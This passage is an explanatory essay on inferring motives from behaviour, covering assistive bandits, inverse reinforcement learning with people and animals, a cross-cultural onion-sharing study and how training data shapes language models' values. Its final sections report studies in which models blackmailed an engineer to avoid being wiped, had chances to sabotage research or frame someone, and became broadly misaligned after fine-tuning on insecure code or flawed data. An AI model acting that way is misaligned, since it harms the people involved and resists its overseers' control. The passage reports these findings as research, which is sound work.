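*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that tries to help a person in this position. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options with unknown rewards, like a row of slot machines. In each round, the person requests an option and the robot decides whether to follow the request. Only the person sees the resulting reward.

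If the person already knows what she likes and makes only occasional mistakes, the robot can simply choose whatever she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected loss then stays finite however long this goes on. If she is still learning what she likes, the same rule can fail permanently. Suppose a familiar café is worth 5 points to her every night, while a new bistro is worth 7 on average but varies. Her first dinner at the bistro is worth only 3. If she always requests the place with the better average so far, she will ask for the café from then on. The robot takes these requests as evidence that she prefers the café and keeps booking it, so she loses an average of 2 points a night.

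A robot that models her as a learner can avoid this by overriding some of her requests so that she tries each option often enough to judge it. Chan and colleagues prove that such a robot can reduce the average loss to zero over time if she requests the option with the best average so far more often than any other.

The people who learn best on their own aren't always the easiest to help. Someone who returns to a restaurant after a good night and switches after a bad one will, on her own, keep going to worse restaurants on a fixed share of evenings. But if every night is either good or bad, her next request to the robot always reveals which it was. The robot then knows everything she has experienced, and together they can do as well as the best possible learner.

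Giles and Chan (2020) found something similar for inverse reinforcement learning in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*. In one of their examples, two actions each lead to an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows that her choice of action makes no difference, so her choice doesn't show which fruit she prefers. A learner doesn't know this, so if she gets an apple and repeats the action, she probably likes apples.

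Learners can even reveal differences between reward functions that experts in the same environment cannot. Giles and Chan created four reward functions that differed only by potential shaping, so a demonstrator who had finished learning would behave the same way under all of them. When they simulated a demonstrator that was still learning, an algorithm that modelled the learning identified the right reward function with near certainty. This probably worked because the learner started with a value of zero for every action. Adding a constant to all the values in a state therefore changes how tried actions compare with untried ones. People may not start from zero, so this method may not work with them.

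An algorithm that mistook a learner for an expert inferred the reward poorly. In a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, after 181 demonstrations from a learner, it gave the right one a probability barely above the 4% expected from guessing. Assuming the wrong kind of learning usually did less harm. For one simulated learner, the algorithm gave the right reward function a probability of at least 20% under most of the learning rules it might have assumed. Learners did not always reveal more than experts, and in this grid they revealed less when demonstrators made few random choices.

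Watching people learn might also help separate the wet-road driver's two fears. If a new driver carries on as before after a skid but slows down after her first fine, this suggests that she fears fines more than skidding, which years of recordings of her later, careful driving might not show. The observer would have to know about the skid and the fine, and have some idea of how she learns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes the general task as finding a reward that explains each change in a learner's policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the observer knows both the rule by which the learner updates its policy and how fast it learns. That assumption is reasonable for a computer program, but nobody knows the rule or the speed for a new driver.

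### Animals with a known motive

Inferred motives are hard to check in people because their real motives are usually unknown. With animals, an experimenter can create a motive by withholding food or water and then see whether an algorithm infers it.

Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, tried this with the tiny worm *C. elegans*. They kept worms at 20°C with or without food, then placed 80 to 150 at a time on a plate that had no food and was warmer at one end. Well-fed worms head for the temperature they lived at, while starved worms avoid it.

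The model assumes that a worm balances what it wants against the effort of changing course. Its chance of moving from state s to state s' is

$$\pi(s' \mid s) \propto P(s' \mid s)\, \exp\big(v(s')\big)$$

where P is how likely it would be to get there by carrying on without effort, and v is the value of being there. For example, suppose a worm would drift to a warmer or a cooler spot equally often. If it goes to the warmer one 73% of the time, the model infers that the warmer spot is worth about 1 more.

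For the fed worms, the inferred reward favoured staying at 20°C, so the algorithm recovered their known preference. This was an easy test, because the worms visibly gathered around 20°C. The method was more useful for showing how they got there. The fed worms used both the temperature and whether it was rising or falling, while the starved worms used only the temperature. Experiments with worms that had defective heat-sensing neurons linked one type, AFD, to the fed worms' ability to head for 20°C.

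But the inferred reward for the fed worms depended only on temperature, although the experimenters knew that the worms sought that temperature because of food. An agent trained on this reward would seek 20°C even where it had never found food, and would keep seeking it after starving there. Adding the worm's feeding history to the state could solve this, but someone would have to know in advance that food mattered.

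Several studies have used recordings of mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. Ten of the mice had restricted access to water and could drink at one end point, at most once every 90 seconds. A fixed reward for being at that point would not reflect that a mouse gains no water by returning right after a drink. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) therefore lets the inferred reward switch over time and depend on what the animal has recently done. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) learns from the data how much of this history matters, and fitted the mice's behaviour better. It divides the behaviour into a few "intentions", each with its own reward.

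When the researchers allowed three intentions, one of them led clearly from the entrance to the water port, and the switches between intentions matched visits to the port and to the home cage. The algorithm had therefore identified what the thirsty mice were looking for, but it had not captured thirst itself. An agent trained on a reward for reaching the port would keep returning when it no longer needed water, unless the state recorded how thirsty it was. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) used 200 paths from thirsty mice and 207 from mice with free access to water, which would allow a stricter test. A reward that captured thirst should predict both groups' behaviour, given which mice were thirsty.

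The researchers identified the other two intentions as going home and exploring. They chose three intentions because adding a fourth hardly improved the predictions and because the task had only two obvious events, drinking and going home. "Exploring" therefore seems to cover most of what the mice did the rest of the time. The label doesn't show whether the mice wanted novelty, information or control.

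Brain measurements offer another way to check inferred rewards when no experimenter has set the motive. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the spontaneous behaviour of mice and compared them with recordings of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, in one brain region. The correlation was around 0.3. This is encouraging because the algorithm used only the behaviour, but the inferred reward accounts for only about 9% of the variation in dopamine. Even a perfect match would leave the mouse's motive uncertain, because a rise in dopamine at a new corner doesn't show what the mouse hoped to find there.

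## Altruism learned from watching people play

Someone who gives something up to help a stranger may care about the stranger, expect a favour in return or want to look generous. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to pass this kind of helping from people to artificial agents. They argue that no single code of values suits every culture, so an AI system should learn values by observing the people around it, as a child does.

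### A costly onion

Participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks work in separate halves of a kitchen, and each earns 10 points for every onion soup they deliver within 60 seconds. A soup takes three onions. The left-hand cook has onions close to the stove, while the right-hand cook has to walk much further for theirs. The left-hand cook can help by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but this takes time away from making soup.

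In the first and third rounds, each participant played on the left. The other cook was a program, but participants didn't know this. Whenever it walked past empty-handed, it called for help by showing an exclamation mark on the bridge. In the second round, participants moved to the right, and the program on the left either gave them onions or never did.

The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino group to help more because earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivist. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14.

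### From onions to a reward

Oliveira and colleagues cut the recordings of the first round into 2,958 short sequences. Each began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. Only 476 sequences, about 16%, ended on the bridge. The researchers then ran a method called maximum entropy deep IRL separately on each group's sequences. A small neural network calculates a reward for each situation in the game, and an agent trains on that reward. The algorithm then compares how often people and the agent were in each situation s:

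$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(s)} = \mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$$

Here μ_D(s) is how often people were in s, and E[μ(s)] is how often the agent is expected to be there. The algorithm raises the reward for s if the first number is higher and lowers it if the second is higher. For example, if people left an onion on the bridge in 20% of sequences and the agent did so in 5%, the algorithm would raise the reward for having an onion there. The agent then trains again, and the cycle repeats.

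The network's input was 18 numbers that the researchers chose by hand and adjusted based on training results. Fourteen described where the agent was, which way it faced and whether it was carrying an onion along the shortest path to the stove. The other four showed whether the agent had an onion, whether the other cook had one, whether one was on the bridge, and whether any were in the pot.

Onions in the pot had a high value in both groups' rewards. An onion on the bridge and the other cook having an onion were each valued more in the Latino group's reward than in the White group's. If onions in one's own pot are worth 1, the other cook having an onion is worth 0.27 in the Latino group's reward and 0.08 in the White group's.

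Oliveira and colleagues describe this as learning values implicitly, which is true of the weights, since nobody specified how much helping should count. But the researchers included two inputs that describe helping almost directly. Without them, the learned reward could have reflected concern for the other cook only indirectly, for example as a reward for standing near the bridge. Abbeel and Ng's driving program depended on its designers' list of features in the same way.

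The 0.27 weight may also partly reflect onions that the other cook already had, rather than what participants hoped to achieve by sharing. Each sequence ended when the participant put the onion down, so the other cook would normally have picked up a shared onion only after the sequence was over.

The researchers compared the agents by a sharing ratio, the average reward per step for taking an onion to the bridge divided by the average reward per step for taking it to the pot. The agent trained on Latino participants had a higher ratio than the one trained on White participants. Both ratios fell between those of an agent trained on sequences in which the cook always shared and one trained on sequences in which the cook never did. Without further training, the agents kept the same order in six new kitchens where sharing took more or less effort.

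In its account of the study, the University of Washington, where the researchers worked, describes the first agent as giving away more onions. But the sharing ratio doesn't show how often either agent would share, because it compares the reward per step of two paths, while an agent chooses by total reward. The researchers also didn't ask people to play in the new kitchens, so there was no human behaviour there to compare the agents with.

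### Keep or donate

The most ambitious test applied the learned values to a different task, called Keep or Donate. An agent starts with 5 units of money and a poorer agent with 2. At every step, each has to pay 1 unit, or 2 units with 20% probability. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the poorer one receives 2. At each step, the first agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit.

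On average, the first agent earns 1.25 units per step and has expenses of 1.2, so it has little to spare. The poorer agent earns 0.25 and has the same expenses, so it needs far more than the first agent can give.

The researchers reused two of the learned weights, applying the one for "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" and the one for "onions in pot" to "I have the resource". They also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. New agents learned to play by trial and error over 100,000 episodes, and the researchers tested each on 100 episodes of 100 steps. The agent with the Latino group's weight donated more often than the one with the White group's weight. This was still true when the researchers doubled the episode length or changed the probabilities of the expenses.

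A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a donated unit saves the poorer agent from spending one step with nothing. The donor gains the weight w for that step. If the donor later needs the unit, it spends a step with nothing itself, so it loses the 1 point for having money and receives the penalty of 1, a total loss of 2. Donating is therefore worthwhile when the chance of needing the unit is below w/2.

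| Agent | Weight on the other agent having money | Donates if the chance of needing the unit is below |
|---|---|---|
| Never shares | 0 | 0% |
| White participants | 0.08 | 4% |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 13.5% |
| Always shares | 1 | 50% |

These weights made the order of the results almost certain before the test was run. An optimal agent that gives more weight to another agent's money can't leave that agent without money for longer than it would with a lower weight, wherever the weight came from. The test does show that the difference between weights of 0.08 and 0.27 is large enough to affect behaviour.

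The researchers acknowledge that they made the connection between donating money and sharing onions by hand, so the study doesn't show that an agent can recognise the resemblance by itself. They could also have connected the two differently. The original inputs included "agent has onion", which seems a closer match for "I have the resource" than onions in a pot. The reward recorded only whether the other agent had any money, so a donation to an agent that already had plenty would have earned nothing extra. That could explain why the agents tended to donate when the other one had run out, which looks like sensitivity to need.

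A stronger test would be to have the same people play Keep or Donate. Oliveira and colleagues suggest this and write that a mismatch would mean the agents were culturally misaligned. They also cite a study in which Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the researcher presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If a change of description can alter how people share, a weight learned from how they share onions may not apply to money. Rajesh Rao, the study's senior researcher, expects the method to scale with larger and more varied datasets.

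### Why the players helped

A participant who shares an onion may want to save the other cook a long walk, but there are other possible reasons. Ward and colleagues proposed a test that would reveal each reason through a different change to the game.

| Why a participant shares | A change after which they would stop |
|---|---|
| To save the other cook a long walk | The other cook's onions are just as close |
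| To get help in return | The other cook will never be able to help |
| To be thought well of | Nobody can tell who left the onion |
| Because sharing seems to be part of the game | The instructions say that it isn't expected |

The first round included none of these changes. The bridge was named after cooperation and the partner kept asking for help, so participants may well have thought that good players share. They also received $2 however many soups they made, so giving away an onion lowered only their score. Oliveira and colleagues note that playing for real money might have changed the difference between the groups, and that they measured only behaviour, not what participants believed or intended.

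The later rounds give some evidence of reciprocity. Participants who had received onions in the second round shared about twice as many per soup in the third as in the first. Those who had received none shared about as much as before, although they too had experienced the long walk. Receiving help therefore made people more generous, while experiencing the disadvantage alone did not. Those who were helped may have been repaying a favour, or may have learned from the other cook how people were supposed to play.

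The agents could not learn any of this, because the researchers trained them only on the first round and none of the 18 inputs recorded whether the other cook had ever helped. The learned reward for the other cook having onions would be the same whether that cook was selfish or generous. The inputs also didn't include how far the other cook had to walk, so the reward would be just as high if that cook had the easier kitchen, although Oliveira and colleagues hoped it might capture a sense of fairness.

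### Two averages

Each agent learned from the pooled behaviour of a group, although people within a group differed a great deal. The standard deviations in sharing were 0.28 for Latino participants and 0.21 for White participants, each larger than the group's average. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. The agent trained on Latino participants would therefore be a poor guide to what a particular Latino player wanted.

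The cultural groups also differed in gender balance, with women making up 78% of the White group but only 52% of the Latino group. Men shared more than women in the first round, and this difference was about twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. Latino participants still shared more after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics. But the researchers sorted the training sequences only by cultural group, so gender may explain part of the difference between the two agents.

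Pooling can also produce a value that nobody holds. If half of a group shares every onion and the other half shares none, an agent that matches the group will share about half the time. Oliveira and colleagues also warn that an agent could absorb prejudice from the people it observes, and suggest filters on what it learns and does. To write those filters, someone would have to name at least some values explicitly.

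### What children take from adults

The case for learning values by observation relies heavily on how children learn. Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist and one of Oliveira's co-authors, says in the University of Washington's account that children's values are more "caught" than "taught". The team was inspired by earlier research in which 19-month-olds from Latino and Asian households were more inclined to altruism than other children. Imitation experiments show that children learn a lot by watching, but they don't always learn a motive.

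In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) let 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to do something with each of five objects. For example, the adult pulled at the ends of a toy dumbbell, but one hand kept slipping off. When the children got the objects, they completed the intended act in 80% of trials. Children who had seen the adult succeed did so in 76%, and those who had seen no attempt did so in 20–24%. In a second experiment, 60% of children pulled the dumbbell apart after seeing a person's hand slip, but only 10% did after seeing a mechanical device make the same movements.

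A cloned policy would have copied the slipping hand, and an IRL algorithm that assumed perfect choices would have inferred that the adult wanted to let go. The children evidently allowed for mistakes after seeing only three attempts. But they inferred a goal rather than a motive: they knew that the dumbbell was supposed to come apart without knowing why anyone would want it to. The adult was failing deliberately for the experiment, so the children had inferred a goal he didn't have. Meltzoff also leaves open whether they attributed an intention to the adult's mind or only saw that the action had a goal.

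Children sometimes copy the method as well as the result. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2002, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Later, 69% of the infants used their own heads if her hands had been free, compared with 21% if she had been holding a blanket around herself. The researchers concluded that infants consider whether a method makes sense, and infer that an adult who could have used her hands but didn't probably had a good reason to use her head. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* describes a replication that suggests a simpler explanation, that something in the experiment had distracted the infants, so it is uncertain whether they were reasoning about the adult's choices.

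Older children copy steps that plainly do nothing. Horner and Whiten (2005, *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*) showed chimpanzees and 3- to 4-year-olds how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, and then used a second hole to reach the reward. With an opaque box, a typical chimpanzee that had not yet seen the clear one put the stick into the useless hole in 59% of its attempts. With a clear box, where the barrier was visible, the figure fell to 6%. The children copied the useless step with both boxes.

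Children in a pilot study said they thought the game was about copying. In the main experiment, the demonstrator therefore told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward and left the room, but they still copied the useless step. Horner and Whiten suggest that children may be more susceptible to cultural conventions. If so, the demonstrator's actions partly triggered a motive the children already had, such as wanting to do things the accepted way. Some of the people who shared onions may have had the same motive.

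Children can also recognise what someone wants without coming to want it themselves. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* includes a task with two foods, crackers and broccoli. An adult shows disgust at the one the child prefers and delight at the other, then asks for some. Children in earlier research passed at about 18 months, by handing over the food the adult liked. They used what they had learned about the adult's tastes to help, but their own tastes did not change.

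Standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't separate what another person wants from what the agent wants, because the agent pursues the inferred reward as its own. A child who learned this way from an adult eating broccoli would start eating broccoli. Keeping the two separate seems better for helping, because a helper needs to know what the other person wants and to care whether they get it. Oliveira's agents had a fixed preference for other agents having onions or money, and would have supplied them even to an agent that wanted neither.

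Some evidence suggests that young children do care. According to *A construct divided*, a review of research on helping, two-year-olds show signs of bodily arousal when someone can't reach a goal. The arousal falls when that person gets help, whether from the child or from somebody else. A child who only wanted praise for helping should be less satisfied when another person steps in. This is close to the kind of evidence Ward and colleagues' definition requires.

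### Acting on approval after it stops

Children also learn from praise and criticism, which Oliveira's agents never received. This raises the question of why good behaviour lasts once the praise stops. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose that a learner builds a model of its caregiver's approval and then rewards itself according to that model. The agent's total reward at each step is

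$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s is the caregiver's approval, and R_i is the agent's prediction of that approval. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards.

In the first experiment, an agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid with three obstacles. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045, and the caregiver, a simple program, gave a reward of 0.4 when the agent reached a green square. After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver left. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the square, which was the right response, since moving still carried a penalty but no longer led to a reward. An agent with a model of the caregiver's approval kept reaching the square as successfully as one whose caregiver had stayed.

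The model also helped in harder grids. Agents trained with one obstacle while the caregiver was present, then continued to learn from predicted approval in grids with five. They did significantly better than agents that stopped learning when the caregiver left, and not significantly worse than agents that still received real approval. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner explain that a model of approval only has to evaluate one step at a time, whereas a policy has to get a whole sequence of moves right. This supports the general argument for learning a reward instead of copying behaviour.

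In a test of helping, a boulder blocked another player's way to the green square. The caregiver rewarded the agent when that player arrived, which was possible only if the agent moved the boulder. After the caregiver left, the agent with the model kept clearing the way in new grids, while the one without it stopped. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the "warm glow" that people feel when they help. But the boulder was in the way in every grid, so the results don't show whether the agent would also have moved it when the other player had a clear path.

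The method can fail if the caregiver leaves too early. When the researchers trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the agent's predicted approval went up while it reached the square less and less often. It had found a loop of moves that the model wrongly scored as good, and it repeated it instead of going to the square. Each doubling of the number of rewards cut the model's prediction error roughly tenfold.

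Approval can also be ambiguous, and more feedback would not solve this problem. A real caregiver might praise the agent as soon as it moved the boulder, because its part was then done. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that their agent would then learn that moving boulders was the goal, rather than a way of helping someone. Similarly, a child whose parent says "well done" when they hand over a toy has to work out whether the parent approves of giving things away or of making the other child happy.

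The agent also didn't learn to want approval, because Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assumed that learners are socially motivated, added approval to the reward, and programmed the switch to predicted approval. The caregiver determined what the agent found rewarding, but only because the researchers had given the agent a counterpart to an innate social drive.

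## Language models: examples of good conduct and the reasons behind them

A recording of someone sharing onions doesn't show why they shared them, but people often explain their actions in writing. Novels explain why characters lie or stay loyal, and people on internet forums explain why they quit a job or forgave a friend. Language models learn from text like this, so their training data describes motives as well as actions. These explanations might determine which motive a model learns when the actions alone do not.

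Developers usually train language models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of mostly human writing. This is close to behavioural cloning, with authors as the demonstrators. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT. They often start with supervised fine-tuning, which is also cloning because it trains the model to reproduce example conversations. Reinforcement learning usually follows.

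*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a language model has to represent what each of them wants. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining gives a model a large set of such characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, developers may not have to create a motive, because a few examples could be enough to select a character that already has it. The researchers are unsure how complete this account is.

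### One set of examples, two explanations

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations can determine which value a model learns from ambiguous examples. They wrote two sets of guidelines that recommended the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set explained these preferences as valuing affordable things, and the other as valuing American things. For each set, the researchers generated documents discussing it and trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on them. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

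The first copy's answers came to favor affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second copy's answers became more pro-American on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues call the extra stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

This is close to a direct test of whether behaviour determines a motive. In the cheese conversations, both values recommend the same choices, as they do in recordings of the wet-road driver on roads with speed cameras. The researchers kept these examples identical, changed only the explanation, and tested the models where the two values lead to different choices. The models differed, so the examples alone can't have determined what they learned. However, the test shows how the models generalised, not necessarily that they share the reasons behind the examples. To find out whether the first copy prefers cream cheese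 *because* it is affordable, someone would have to tell it that Brie now costs less.

The documents might also have made a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever it then learned about cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and separated the two effects. If T is how strongly a model expresses a value, the effect of combining documents and cheese is

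$$T(\text{both}) - T(\text{cheese only}) - T(\text{documents only}) + T(\text{neither})$$

Suppose the four scores are 0.70, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.45. The documents add 0.20 with the cheese conversations and 0.15 without them, so only 0.05 comes from the combination. Across six models and two values, Baines and colleagues found a clearly positive combination effect in six of the twelve cases, a marginal one in another, and no effect distinguishable from zero in the other five. For Llama, the effect was 0.16 for American values but −0.04 for affordability. Explanations can therefore change what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but not reliably at this scale.

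### When a few examples disagree

Baines and colleagues also built a larger test, in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. A dispatcher might always choose the cheapest crew, a motive they call Coin, or might follow the Charter, a set of rules that shares out work among qualified crews, for example by favouring those with fewer voyages that year. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of dispatcher or the other. They then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In another version, they replaced 164 of these examples (2%) with ones that fitted only the motive the documents had not described.

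| Motive in the documents | Choices that follow it, all examples ambiguous | Choices that follow it, 2% of examples against it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Coin | 92% | 46% |

When all the examples were ambiguous, the documents determined which motive the model learned, but 164 examples were enough to outweigh the documents. A dispatcher who follows the Charter would make the recorded choice in only 98% of the examples, while one who minimises cost would make it in all of them. The few conflicting examples are therefore evidence that the dispatcher is minimising cost.

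The result is worrying for developers, though, because real training data contains mistakes, and a 2% error rate could teach a model a motive that nobody intended. Developers might not discover the problem by talking to the model. The Charter model that had switched to choosing cheap crews still described and endorsed the Charter about as often as the model that followed it.

Reinforcement learning further weakened the connection between documents and behaviour. Baines and colleagues trained another model on the Charter documents, then rewarded it for correct answers on ambiguous cases without letting it reason first. It then followed the Charter only 8 percentage points more often than a model that had never seen the documents, compared with 34 points after supervised fine-tuning. When versions were allowed to reason, they often used ideas from the Charter, sometimes in its exact words,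 to narrow down the options, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

In the cheese experiment, the explanations came in separate documents. They can also be included in the examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried this after its models sometimes behaved very badly in tests the researchers call honeypots. In one test, a model handling a company's email learns that a man is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair if he went ahead. Other honeypots gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

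The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar honeypots, situations that offer the assistant an unethical option, in which it did not take that option. They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be honest and to leave important decisions to people, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still always declined in these responses, but it was more likely to discuss its ethics and values. A third dataset replaced the honeypots with conversations in which a user asked for advice about their own dilemma and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer.

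| Examples added in training | Amount of text (tokens) | Average misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| The assistant declines and discusses its values | 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| The assistant advises someone else | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice dataset was the most impressive because it was far smaller and its conversations were nothing like the tests, in which the model itself had something to lose. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on honeypots. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models.

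Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations of good behaviour are often insufficient, and that teaching the principles behind it can work better. Their evidence supports this, although the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of including reasons. Responses written under instructions to be honest and transparent may have been better in other ways. For the advice dataset, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, and without it misconduct was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the judgement in the answers as well as the explanations.

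The conclusion also depends on what counts as a demonstration. In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash first on documents about its intended traits and then on conversations that demonstrated them. They found that the conversations instilled the traits robustly, even in situations unlike the training data.

A model can also imitate a stated reason without acting on it. If the wet-road driver says "someone could be hurt" each time she brakes, a clone can learn both the braking and the sentence without connecting them, as happened with the models that quoted the Charter and then chose the cheapest crew. The advice dataset is better evidence of a connection because the model learned to recommend decent conduct to other people and then behaved decently itself. In one published transcript, it considered blackmailing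 Kyle, described this as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and accepted being wiped.

### Knowing the principles and adopting them

Anthropic has also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It added fictional stories in which AI systems behave well and the narration explains why. Training on both reduced the models' rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that retained more of the constitution tended to blackmail less.

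But these models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The difference remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character. Like the toddlers who knew that an adult liked broccoli, a model may know Claude's values without adopting them.

The benefits of this training lasted through a further round of reinforcement learning. However, the tasks in that round rewarded harmless behaviour, so it doesn't test the claim that motives learned by imitation won't survive much stronger reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating.

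Li and colleagues found a similar benefit in other companies' models. They wrote guidelines about self-preservation that explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. After training on documents about these guidelines and then on ordinary conversations, two Qwen models misbehaved in 5% and 7% of tests, down from 68% and 54%. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning but no documents gave rates of 48% and 14%, although with many more conversations it matched the document-based training on one of the two models.

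Baines and colleagues reproduced the improvement but again found it fragile. When they reversed 2% of the example conversations, one model's misconduct rate rose from 6% to 31%. Without the explanatory documents the rate was 65%, so they still gave considerable protection.

Li and colleagues then compared three versions of a set of guidelines. The first contained only five rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third, as long as the second, instead added many detailed subrules to the same five. Both additions reduced misconduct, but the explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. One model did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

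Both companies' guidance now puts more weight on reasons. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its guidance around five values, removed many detailed style instructions, and described work on training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

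This differs from the proposal to pass on motives without describing them, because someone at each company had to decide which motives a model should have and write them down. But they could use ordinary prose and didn't have to turn honesty or care into a formula.

### Insecure code, with and without a request

Training can also teach a motive that nobody wrote down. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which users asked for programming help and the assistant gave them code with security flaws without warning them. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

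They also ran a control in which the assistant gave the same insecure code, but users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on these conversations did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant that fulfils such a request need not have bad intentions, whereas one that hides flaws in code it gives a user probably does.

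If the model had learned only a habit of writing insecure code, the request should have made no difference to how it talked about medicine or politics. Marks and colleagues explain the result by supposing that training on a response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning because the model's later behaviour reflects a plausible motive for the recorded act, although no algorithm searches for a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot supply the assumptions needed to infer a motive, and the model seems to get them from what it has learned about people from text.

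Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested models trained on the legitimate requests in *Conditional misalignment*, and their results make the control less clear-cut. GPT-4.1 almost never gave a misaligned answer to ordinary questions. But when the same questions came with phrases like those in the training data, such as a mention of class materials and a note about legitimate purposes, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case, and GPT-4o gave only 0.3%. The legitimate request therefore changed most of what the models learned, but GPT-4.1 still showed some of the bad conduct when prompts resembled its training data.

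The same study shows how narrow such a tie can be. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A person who wanted to hurt others would usually still want to when the topic changed. Words like "malice" may therefore describe a model's behaviour in one context without describing a general motive.

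### Where the bad character comes from

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning a model on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect as fine-tuning it on insecure code. To find the cause, they then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks the activity down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", mattered most. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better.

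Reinforcement learning also produced the effect, even though the model received only a score for each wrong answer and had no examples to copy. Since a score carries so little information, Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on something already present in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant internal pattern in a model before any harmful fine-tuning, which supports this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text associated with such patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

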